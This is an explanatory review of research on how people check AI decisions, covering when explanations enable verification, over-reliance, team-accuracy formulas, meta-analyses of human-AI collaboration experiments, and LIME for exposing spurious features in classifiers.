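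Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can help people check it in one task but not in another. If the AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer without reading further. In Fok and Weld's contrasting example, the AI labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The reader would have to read the whole review to know that the label was wrong, and would then not need the highlights.

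Psychologists had similarly found that a group of people will get a mathematical puzzle right if one member has the right answer and the others can recognise it as correct. Fok and Weld contrast such puzzles with judgments about loan applications, for which there may be no way to demonstrate the right answer.

### Partial and misleading checks

Even the maze path can verify only a "yes" answer. A path through a wall doesn't prove that the answer is "no", because a legal path may still exist. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020), in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, describe a similar asymmetry in a study of toxic online comments. Explanations reduced the number of harmless comments that people judged toxic, but increased the number of toxic comments they missed. They suggest that people find it easier to clear a phrase the model has wrongly flagged than to notice one it has missed.

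A partial check may still be worth having. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of a maze path would save enough effort to help. They also consider a maze where the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest path. They predict that showing a path to the recommended exit would not help much, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. The last prediction seems too optimistic, because a reviewer could confirm that all three paths are legal and compare their lengths, but would have to trust that there is no shorter path to either exit the AI did not recommend.

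Explanations that reveal a clear fault can help people reject an answer. If a system diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare because an AI is often "plausible but wrong", giving a reasonable explanation for a wrong answer, as with the film review. An AI can also give a right answer with a faulty explanation. For example, it may correctly say that a maze has a valid path but highlight one that crosses a wall. A reviewer who answers "no" because of the highlighted path makes a mistake, and a more careful reviewer has to solve the maze from scratch, which saves no time.

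Some outcomes also depend on things nobody can know at the time, so no explanation can verify that a loan applicant will default next year. The loan officer who learns that an illness caused the earlier defaults has a reason to change the estimate, but this falls well short of verifying the prediction in Fok and Weld's sense.

### The survey of earlier studies

Fok and Weld compared their theory with 29 results from published studies. They judged that the explanations enabled verification in five cases, and all five showed complementary performance. These cases involved quiz questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive rationales. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no complementary performance. The remaining three showed it, but people performed as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

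Biran and McKeown's stock experiment is the first entry, with a "no" for both verification and complementary performance. Both labels fit, because a text about momentum can't establish what a share price will do over the next ten days, and the annotators' best reported accuracy was far below the model's.

The perfect match between verification and success is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld assigned the labels after the studies' results were public. They gave a "no" to written rationales for questions about long documents and a "yes" to interactive rationales for long multiple-choice questions. The table has no separate measure of how easy checking was, such as the time it took. Classifying the tasks before running the experiments would be a stronger test.

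### How accurate the checking has to be

Fok and Weld give a numerical example of a very weak AI that is still useful. The AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right 10% of the time. A person named Avery is right 80% of the time alone. The explanations let Avery recognise every right answer the AI gives, and Avery solves the other cases alone. Together they are right on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the images. Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone, reaches 55% with the same AI.

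This assumes that checking is perfect and free. The following extension to imperfect checking does not appear in their paper. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the person's. The person accepts a share t of the AI's right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, so f is the rate of over-reliance. After rejecting an answer, the person solves the case alone and is right with probability h. Team accuracy is then:

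a·t + [1 − a·t − (1 − a)·f]·h = h + a·t·(1 − h) − (1 − a)·f·h

The term a·t·(1 − h) is the gain from accepting right answers where the person would have been wrong. The last term is the loss from accepting wrong answers where the person would have been right. The team beats the person if the gain is larger than the loss, which means:

t/f > [h/(1 − h)] ÷ [a/(1 − a)]

The right-hand side is the person's odds of being right divided by the AI's. For a person who is right 80% of the time, the results are:

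| What the person accepts | AI right 10% | AI right 50% | AI right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right answers, no wrong ones | 82% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% of right answers, 10% of wrong ones | 74.6% | 85% | 90.2% |
| 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones | 60.2% | 77% | 85.4% |
| Everything | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| **t/f must exceed** | **36** | **4** | **1.7** |

Avery can gain at most two percentage points from the AI that is right 10% of the time, and loses that whole gain by accepting one in 36 of its wrong answers. With an AI that is right half the time, Avery can gain more and can accept a larger share of wrong answers before losing the gain. So a weaker AI's explanations have to be better at exposing its errors.

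*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a formula that gives the same result when the person accepts every right answer. Its model also assumes that a worker who detects an error is equally likely to succeed whatever the AI had answered.

That assumption fails when there are only two possible answers, because rejecting one means choosing the other. Team accuracy is then a·t + (1 − a)(1 − f). Suppose a loan officer is right 85% of the time and the model 70%, and the officer accepts 90% of the model's right decisions and 30% of its wrong ones. The team is right 84% of the time, slightly less than the officer alone. The formula for many possible answers would give 86.8%.

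### Shared errors and checking time

The formula also assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's, which is how it gives 82% for Avery's team. In practice some cases are hard for both. With perfect checking, the team stays at Avery's 80% if the AI is right only on images that Avery would have classified correctly, and reaches 90% if the AI is right only on images that Avery would have got wrong. A weak AI whose strengths differ from its reviewer's can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes as the reviewer.

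Confidence scores don't solve this problem. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied yes-or-no predictions in which each party gives well-calibrated probabilities, so that events it rates 70% likely happen 70% of the time. They proved that any fixed rule for combining these probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it always follows the same party except perhaps when the other is certain. For a weaker AI, this would mean following the person unless the AI's answer is certainly right. The person can be certain of a maze path after checking that it's legal, but not of an answer that only comes with a 95% confidence score.

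Checking also takes time. Suppose a person needs w minutes to do a task and c minutes to check the AI's answer, the AI is right with probability a, and the check is perfect. Checking first and redoing the failures takes c + (1 − a)·w minutes on average, which saves time only if c is less than a·w. For a one-hour task, the check must take under six minutes if the AI is right 10% of the time, and under 30 if it is right half the time.

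In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), tasks took professionals seven hours on average, and the best model tested did at least as well as the professional on 47.6% of them. By the rule above, a perfect check could take up to 3.3 hours. Expert graders took over an hour on average for each comparison, which could fit within that limit. But they agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so even checks that long were far from perfect.

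Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how the effort involved affects checking. In their version of the maze task, people had to find which of four exits was the true one. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, slightly less than the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies, and its wrong paths went through walls. Highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where solving was much harder than checking. It made no difference in the small and medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted an effect in the medium ones too.

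Huang and colleagues find that small differences in skill can have large effects on whether people check at all. In their model, the worker weighs the benefit of a correct result against the effort required, and the best choice is usually to delegate everything or nothing. A worker who is slightly worse at detecting errors may therefore switch from careful checking to none. This can be rational for the worker but harm the employer, who loses more from mistakes.

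### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

Many researchers aim for "appropriate reliance", which usually means accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply the standard until the outcome is known. Identical decisions can also get opposite grades. Suppose two loan applications contain the same information and the AI predicts that both applicants will repay. If the first repays and the second defaults, accepting the prediction counts as appropriate for the first applicant but inappropriate for the second.

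They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following whichever party is more likely to be right given what the person knows at the time. If the person knows only how accurate each party is overall, following a weaker AI is never justified. To gain from it, the person must know something about the particular case. An experienced photographer, for example, overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow. A reviewer might know that an AI rarely gives false alarms, and so check only the cases it has cleared.

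Outcome-graded reliance is also a poor guide to team performance. Avery and Blake both accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, so both have perfect reliance by this measure, but one team scores 82% and the other 55%. How often people follow the AI is even less informative. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the range of possible team accuracy is widest when people follow the AI exactly as often as it is right.

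*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates two sources of loss: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it on the wrong cases. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Telling people that an AI is weak may make them accept fewer of its answers, but if the ratio between t and f stays the same, they lose less and still do worse than they would alone.

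Published rates of over-reliance are not always comparable either. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. Vasconcelos and colleagues count every wrong AI answer that people accept, even when they would have been wrong without it.

### What the reviewer already knows

An explanation can expose an error only to someone who knows something about the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, illustrate this with an alien who reads no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball" as the reason for the label "sports", the alien learns how the model behaves, but not whether the label is correct. They prove more generally that if an explanation comes only from the model, and the person has no intuitions about the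 task, it can't help the person detect errors any better than the prediction alone.

They describe two kinds of useful intuition. One concerns relevance, such as knowing that race should play no part in predicting whether someone will reoffend. The other concerns mechanism, such as expecting more education to make reoffending less likely. Either can be wrong. In a set of reviews of Chicago hotels, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review, because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of a particular street. A reviewer who dismissed the word as irrelevant would have rejected good predictions.

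At the other extreme, someone who already knows the right answer doesn't need an explanation to judge the AI's answer. Explanations can therefore help with single decisions mainly when people know enough to recognise a good answer but would struggle to produce one, or would take much longer to do so. People who review a weaker AI usually have relevant knowledge, since they are right more often than it is, but they also have less to gain.

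In an experiment with 242 people, Chen, Feng and colleagues asked participants to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, given that person's age and education. Participants agreed with the AI 54.32% of the time when they saw the real names of these features, and 70.64% of the time when the features were labelled "feature A" and "feature B". People evidently defer more to an AI when they have no knowledge they can use to judge its answer.

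The explanation itself made less difference. Participants who thought that education and age both raised income, and that education mattered more, agreed with the AI 90.71% of the time when its explanation fitted these beliefs and 83.57% of the time when it made the same predictions for reasons that contradicted them. Even if the AI had been right whenever its explanation fitted and wrong whenever it didn't, t/f would have been only about 1.1. The predictions matched what these participants would probably have guessed anyway, so they had little reason to object. The experiment can't show whether intuitions made anyone more accurate, because it measured agreement and its invented profiles had no true incomes.

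### Objections

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that explanations need not enable verification. They prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the case's features and the AI's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Real people may still benefit, because an explanation can point them to information they overlooked or encourage them to use their own knowledge.

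Their reanalysis of earlier experiments gives this only limited support where the AI is weaker. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Lai and colleagues note that such gains could come from people placing more trust in a model that is more accurate than they are. Accepting more answers indiscriminately helps when the AI is stronger, because the required t/f is below 1, but the same extra trust would lower accuracy with a weaker AI.

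*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) is a better counterexample. In the study, people thought aloud while using an AI's predictions. Explanations that scored features increased over-reliance, but showing similar examples helped people and the AI do better together than either did alone. Similar examples can give people a reason to doubt an answer, though they don't prove that it is right. Fok and Weld cite the study as a case where explanations revealed the AI's errors, but don't include it in their table.

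Fok and Weld think an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision, but they concede that people who use an AI repeatedly may learn from faithful explanations what it is good at.

Such learning could produce complementary performance even if the person never verifies a single answer. Suppose a model cites reason X in half its cases, where it is right 90% of the time, and reason Y in the other half, where it is right 10% of the time. Overall, it is right half the time. A person who is right on 80% of both groups could learn to accept the answers that cite X and solve the other cases alone. The team would be right on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85% of cases, even though the person would not know which of the accepted answers were wrong.

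To learn this pattern, people need to find out how earlier cases ended, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Developers could help by reporting, for each reason the model cites, how often it was right on test cases, as Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest. The pattern is also more likely to last if the explanations are faithful. If a model relies on postcodes but its explanations cite defaults, a loan officer may learn when to trust explanations that cite defaults, and that lesson could fail as soon as the bank starts lending in a new area.

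## What experiments found when people checked AI decisions

Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments in which people make decisions with an AI's help. Readers often draw three claims from them that need different evidence: that a weaker AI can help people, that explanations are what helps, and that reviewers notice a faulty model. An experiment shows that the AI helped if people did better with its answers than without them. It shows that the explanations helped only if people who saw them also did better than people who saw the same answers alone. Better overall accuracy doesn't show that anyone noticed a fault, because people can also improve by accepting more of the AI's right answers.

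### People with a weaker AI and people alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) has the largest collection of results. It reviews experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

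The experiments used different scales, such as accuracy, size of error and quality of writing. To combine them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = J × (mean score of the combination − mean score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

The baseline is whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between participants, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the fact that small samples tend to exaggerate effects. A g of 0 means the combination matched the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.46 is a gain of about 4.6 points.

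Across all 370 effect sizes, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). But in the 121 effect sizes where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46, 0.28 to 0.66). In the 249 where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54, −0.71 to −0.37) but better than people alone.

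Part of this difference arises because a person made the final decision, after seeing the AI's output, in more than 95% of the systems. A person who ignores the AI gets their own accuracy, so g is 0 if the person is more accurate than the AI and negative if the AI is more accurate. But ignoring the AI can't explain why people gained from a weaker AI, because gaining takes some skill in choosing when to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

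The gain of 0.46 may be somewhat too high. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the 121 effect sizes separately, they got 0.39 (0.20 to 0.58). They also found signs of publication bias in comparisons between the combination and people alone, meaning that favourable results may have been more likely to be published. This bias would inflate the gain for a weaker AI, because that gain is measured against people alone.

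Results also varied widely around the average, and sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation across the 370 effect sizes. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues (2022), for example, people edited summaries that an AI had written. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI's originals (4.7) but worse than the summaries people wrote alone (5.8).

### The bird-image experiment

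Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the gain from a weaker AI with an experiment on naming birds in photographs, taken from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. The experiment's design affects how the 90% should be interpreted.

Cabrera and colleagues assigned about 25 online workers to each of three groups. One worked without AI, another saw an AI's answers, and the last saw the answers along with warnings about where the AI tended to fail. There was no real model. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves so that everyone would see the same number of errors:

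| Images | Number shown | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all ten species | 20 | 19 |
| Cactus wrens and house wrens | 5 | 2 |
| Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **30** | **22 (73%)** |

Participants were told that the AI was 90% accurate, so they did not know that they were better than it. A reviewer who knows that a system is weak does not have this false impression.

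The 90% figure appears to be for the group that saw the warnings. The confidence interval for that group's advantage over people without AI was 0 to 16 percentage points, and its midpoint of 8 is close to the difference between 81% and 90%. The group that saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than people without AI. None of the participants saw explanations of the answers.

The threshold formula from the previous section shows how well people had to check. With people right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, the ratio of t (the share of right answers accepted) to f (the share of wrong ones accepted) must exceed:

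(0.81 ÷ 0.19) ÷ (0.733 ÷ 0.267) ≈ 1.55

This threshold is easy to meet. Perfect checking would bring the team to about 95%. To reach 90%, people could accept every right answer and 23% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 4.4. They would need a higher ratio if they also rejected some right answers.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful here because the AI's errors were mostly on species that look alike. Counting images doesn't require that assumption. An accuracy of 90% is 27 images out of 30, and the AI was right on 22, so people must have correctly named at least five of the eight birds it got wrong, on average.

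Warnings such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time" made checking easier than it usually is. Someone who reads that beside the answer "red-bellied woodpecker" can guess "red-headed woodpecker" without looking closely at the picture. Few real systems have faults so regular that a reviewer can correct them just by switching to the other class.

The woodpecker results also cast doubt on the idea that people who are better at a task know when to trust an AI. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse on the woodpeckers than people with no AI. They could have told the two species apart on their own, but they followed the AI's mistakes. The warnings restored accuracy. On the wrens, the three groups did not differ significantly.

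Cabrera and colleagues ran the same design on satellite images and hotel reviews. People alone were right on about 90% of the satellite images and the AI on 73%, so even perfect checking of the AI's answers would have raised people's accuracy only to about 97%. Neither the answers nor the warnings significantly changed their overall accuracy.

In the hotel task, people had to say whether a review was genuine or fake, and alone they were right only 55% of the time. The warnings covered very short reviews, where the AI was right 40% of the time, and reviews with more than three exclamation marks, where it was right 20% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, reversing the AI's answer would have been right 60% and 80% of the time. But people who saw the warnings did no better on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to overrule an answer even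 when they knew it was probably wrong. The group's overall accuracy still rose to 69%, mainly because people relied more on the AI for the other reviews, and the AI was better at the task than they were.

### What explanations added

Explanations made almost no difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The average g was −0.25 for the 142 effect sizes with explanations and −0.21 for the 228 without them. But these averages include both AI systems weaker than people and stronger ones. If explanations mainly increase trust, their benefit with a stronger AI and their harm with a weaker one could cancel out. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that factors such as explanations and the type of AI interact, but they had too few studies to test this.

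Experiments that vary only the explanation give better evidence. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. In two, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's accuracy was close to people's. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, while people in pilot studies had scored 87% on beers and 85% on books. On the logic questions, the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

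By these figures, the AI was slightly weaker than people at every task. In the main experiment, though, unassisted people scored only 82% on the beer reviews, slightly below the same AI.

Each condition had about 100 people, who learned after every answer whether they were right. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that had influenced the AI. Some versions did this only for the AI's chosen answer, some did it for both answers, and one showed both only when the AI's confidence was low. Another version used phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand. For the logic questions, the explanations were short written arguments.

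People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but no type of explanation helped significantly more than showing the AI's confidence score. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% of the time when they also saw highlights supporting that answer.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to these results. In the beer task, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked phrases rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the phrases did not make people significantly more accurate.

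Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people's predictions with and without explanations when the AI was stronger than they were. They asked 300 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. Participants worked alone, with the AI's prediction, or with the prediction and a short rule explaining it. The rule listed features that should be enough to determine the prediction, whatever the other features were. Each participant made ten practice decisions and then 50 more, and was told the right answer after each one.

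On the income task, both groups with AI did significantly better than people alone, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other. On the reoffending task, none of the groups differed significantly. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, researchers would have credited the explanations with a gain that came from the predictions.

Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help were more accurate than the AI on the cases they judged. Thirteen of the 14 were predicting reoffending, where the AI's lead over people was small. Of those 13, ten saw only the AI's prediction and three also saw the rules. These results provide no evidence that the rules helped people find the AI's mistakes, though the numbers are too small to show that the rules did harm.

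Experts can show the same pattern as online workers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical literature, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the conditions in sequence, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The comparison also doesn't show whether the AI alone would have beaten the surgeons, so it is evidence about adding heat maps to a prediction rather than about AI that is weaker than people.

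In nearly all these experiments, people could only accept or replace the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an exception by Lee and colleagues (2021), in which physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and gave feedback on individual features, which the AI then used to make its assessment. These assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI without feedback. The therapists were less accurate overall than the AI, but knew something about the features that it could use. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the analysis from the effect of being able to correct it.

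### When people learn the right answers

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments did not test explanations fairly. In the typical study in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection, people made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and were never told the right answers. In the bird experiment, each participant saw only three wrong answers about wrens and four about woodpeckers. People can hardly learn which explanations to trust from so few errors, especially if nobody tells them which answers were wrong.

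Berger and colleagues went back through all 74 studies and sorted the 370 effect sizes by whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning that they learned the right answers. As before, g compares the combination with the better party alone. The intervals contain the true value with 95% probability, according to the statistical model:

| Experiments | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
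| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The clearest result is that people with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate is positive, but its interval includes zero. The difference between the two groups is 0.60 (0 to 0.94), and Berger and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that feedback is associated with better results in experiments with explanations. In experiments without explanations, they found no evidence that feedback mattered. They interpret this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

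The re-analysis can't show that feedback caused the difference, because none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Only ten studies gave any feedback, and only four of those also had explanations. Studies that differ in feedback also differ in tasks, participants and AI systems. When Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of Vaccaro and colleagues' factors in turn, the direction of the effect stayed the same. But with four studies, such adjustments can't separate the effect of feedback from that of everything else the studies had in common. The two teams also sorted some experiments differently, with Berger and colleagues counting 172 effect sizes with explanations and Vaccaro and colleagues counting 142.

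Two of the four studies, one by Bansal and colleagues and the other by Alufaisan and colleagues, don't fit the interpretation well. Bansal and colleagues' participants did better with the AI than people or the AI did alone, but those who saw only the AI's confidence did just as well as those who also saw explanations. Most of Alufaisan and colleagues' participants did worse than the AI despite having both explanations and feedback. Comparisons within these two studies therefore give no reason to think that feedback made the explanations useful. A direct test would vary feedback and explanations separately, using an AI weaker than its reviewers.

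Berger and colleagues also looked at three datasets that recorded every decision. People gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, as long as they had informative signals to learn from. With a weaker AI, they would have to learn which of its answers to follow, which is harder. Feedback is least helpful when it is late or unreliable. A participant judging a beer review learned the answer at once, but a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays.

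### Noticing that the AI is wrong

A person and an AI together can be more accurate than either alone even if the person misses most of the AI's errors. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, the AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, and people who saw its answers and confidence were right on about 44.5. Each review had two possible answers, so the average gain of about 2.5 equals the number of AI errors people corrected minus the number of right answers they rejected. Someone who never rejected a right answer could have reached that score while accepting more than five of the AI's eight errors.

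In two of the three tasks, the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the logic questions, the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, so the AI's wrong answers came with arguments as polished as those for its right ones.

On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by 5% in the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews people found easy, so participants saw clear errors and learned to rely on it less. Someone checking a weaker AI is in a similar position, since its mistakes should often be obvious to a person who knows the task. However, this was only one task, and the overall gain in accuracy was not significant.

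Few participants described using explanations to look for errors. Bansal and colleagues read a sample of their accounts and found that 17 people (5%) had used the explanation to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 (9%) had used it to read faster.

Some experiments cannot detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain, but the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so a participant who accepted everything would have got a perfect score. For a weaker AI, a study like this measures how many right answers people accept but leaves out the wrong answers, which pose most of the danger.

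Studies of clinicians who received wrong advice have been less encouraging. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites research in which incorrect AI advice led radiologists to make wrong decisions about mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays. Jabbour and colleagues tested an AI that they had deliberately biased, for example against elderly and obese patients. According to *An Exploratory Study*, a later paper on AI and urology images, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly. Despite their medical training, they evidently did not detect the fault often enough to protect their decisions.

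A faulty explanation can also do harm when the answer is right. In *Don’t be Fooled* (2024), 160 people made decisions with AI advice, and some received incorrect explanations for correct advice. These explanations lowered the combined performance of people and AI. They also led people to infer faulty ways of doing the task, and the damage to their knowledge lasted after they stopped working with the AI. This is a particular risk with a weaker AI, because the reviewer's better knowledge makes the checking worthwhile. A reviewer who absorbs the AI's bad reasons will catch fewer errors and send back worse corrections.

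Telling people where the AI fails has worked better than asking them to work it out from explanations. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports a benefit for operators controlling a changing system. The warnings about woodpeckers worked in a similar way. Someone has to find a weakness before people can be warned about it, and developers might then be expected to fix it. Cabrera and colleagues argue that warnings are still useful in the meantime, because fixing a known failure can require expensive new data and may cause failures elsewhere.

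Reviewers can sometimes find an AI's weakness without warnings or explanations. One participant who had seen only the AI's answers about birds commented that it was good at identifying the general type of bird but "might get the sub class incorrect", which was the fault the researchers had built in. But the participant's group still did worse on the woodpeckers than people who had no AI.

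## Finding a model's systematic faults from its explanations

The participant who noticed that the AI confused similar birds had found a fault in the model, not just in one answer. Explanations can make such faults easier to find, because the same bad reason may turn up in many cases, including some where the answer was right.

To find a model's systematic faults, people collect its explanations for many cases, look for a recurring feature that someone who knows the task would consider irrelevant, and then change that feature alone to see whether the decisions change. For example, "postcode" at the top of one explanation may mean little to a loan officer, but if it tops 30 out of 40, the officer has reason to suspect the model. The officer still needs to test the suspicion, because the explanations may not reflect how the model actually decides. If changing only the postcode reverses many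 of the 40 decisions, the model relies on it.

A systematic fault often comes from a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but not in real use. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss it because developers usually test a model on a held-back part of the same dataset, where the feature still predicts the answer. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) mentions a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome. A model could score well on that dataset by reading the ID and then fail on new patients. An explanation that listed the ID number as a reason would reveal the fault.

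### How LIME explains a prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues' paper introduced LIME, the surrogate method mentioned in the background section. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. For a text or an image, it goes through these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Create thousands of variations by removing random words or greying out random patches.
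3. Run the model on each variation and record its output.
4. Give each variation a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of at most K parts to the recorded outputs.

The fit minimises this error:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here f(z) is the model's output for variation z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which parts are present. The simple model g(z′) adds up the weights of those parts. The closeness π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variation and the original, and σ sets how quickly a variation's influence falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, the software first selects K parts with lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those K parts.

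Suppose a classifier gives a message a 0.9 probability of being about atheism, and the probability falls to about 0.4 whenever the word "Posting" is removed, whatever else is removed. LIME would give "Posting" a weight of about 0.5 and the other words weights near zero. A reader can see from these weights that the classifier is using part of the message header.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness by training readable models that used at most ten features for any case. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of the features these models used. But the choice of parts limits what LIME can reveal. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no single patch is responsible, so an explanation made of patches can't express the reason. A short sum may also fit badly if the model behaves irregularly even close to the original case. The software can measure the fit and warn the reader.

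### Which cases to show

A reviewer can read only a few explanations, and a random selection may repeat the same reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a selection method called submodular pick. It builds a table W with a row for each case and a column for each feature, and fills in the size of each feature's weight. The importance of feature j is:

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. The method keeps adding the case that raises coverage most until it reaches the number of cases the reviewer is willing to read. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

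For example, suppose two loan explanations each cite both defaults and income, and a third cites only the postcode, all with weights of 1. Defaults and income each have an importance of √2, or about 1.41, and the postcode has an importance of 1. The method first picks one of the two similar cases. The other would add no new features, so the method picks the postcode case next. A random choice of two cases would miss the postcode a third of the time.

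A fault that affects few people may still go unseen, because the method gives low importance to features that appear in few explanations. The method also needs features that mean the same thing in every case, as words do. A patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, and Ribeiro and colleagues left selection for images to future work.

### People diagnosing faults with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages from a Christian internet discussion group from those in an atheist one. It was right on 94.0% of held-back messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheist group. The researchers then trained a second classifier on data from which they had removed many such features, and tested both on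 web pages about the two subjects:

| Classifier | Held-back messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 50% because there were equal numbers of Christian and atheist pages, so the original classifier had learned little that was useful outside the discussion groups. Anyone who chose a classifier by its accuracy on held-back messages would have picked the original one.

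Crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion, but no expertise in machine learning, then saw explanations from both classifiers side by side. Each worker looked at six messages, with six words highlighted per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each way of producing and selecting explanations was tested with 100 workers. They were good at picking the better classifier in every version, and did better when submodular pick chose the messages than when the messages were chosen at random. In earlier research that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, people missed the serious problems in this dataset even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes. Crowd workers also used explanations to improve the worse classifier by marking words for deletion.

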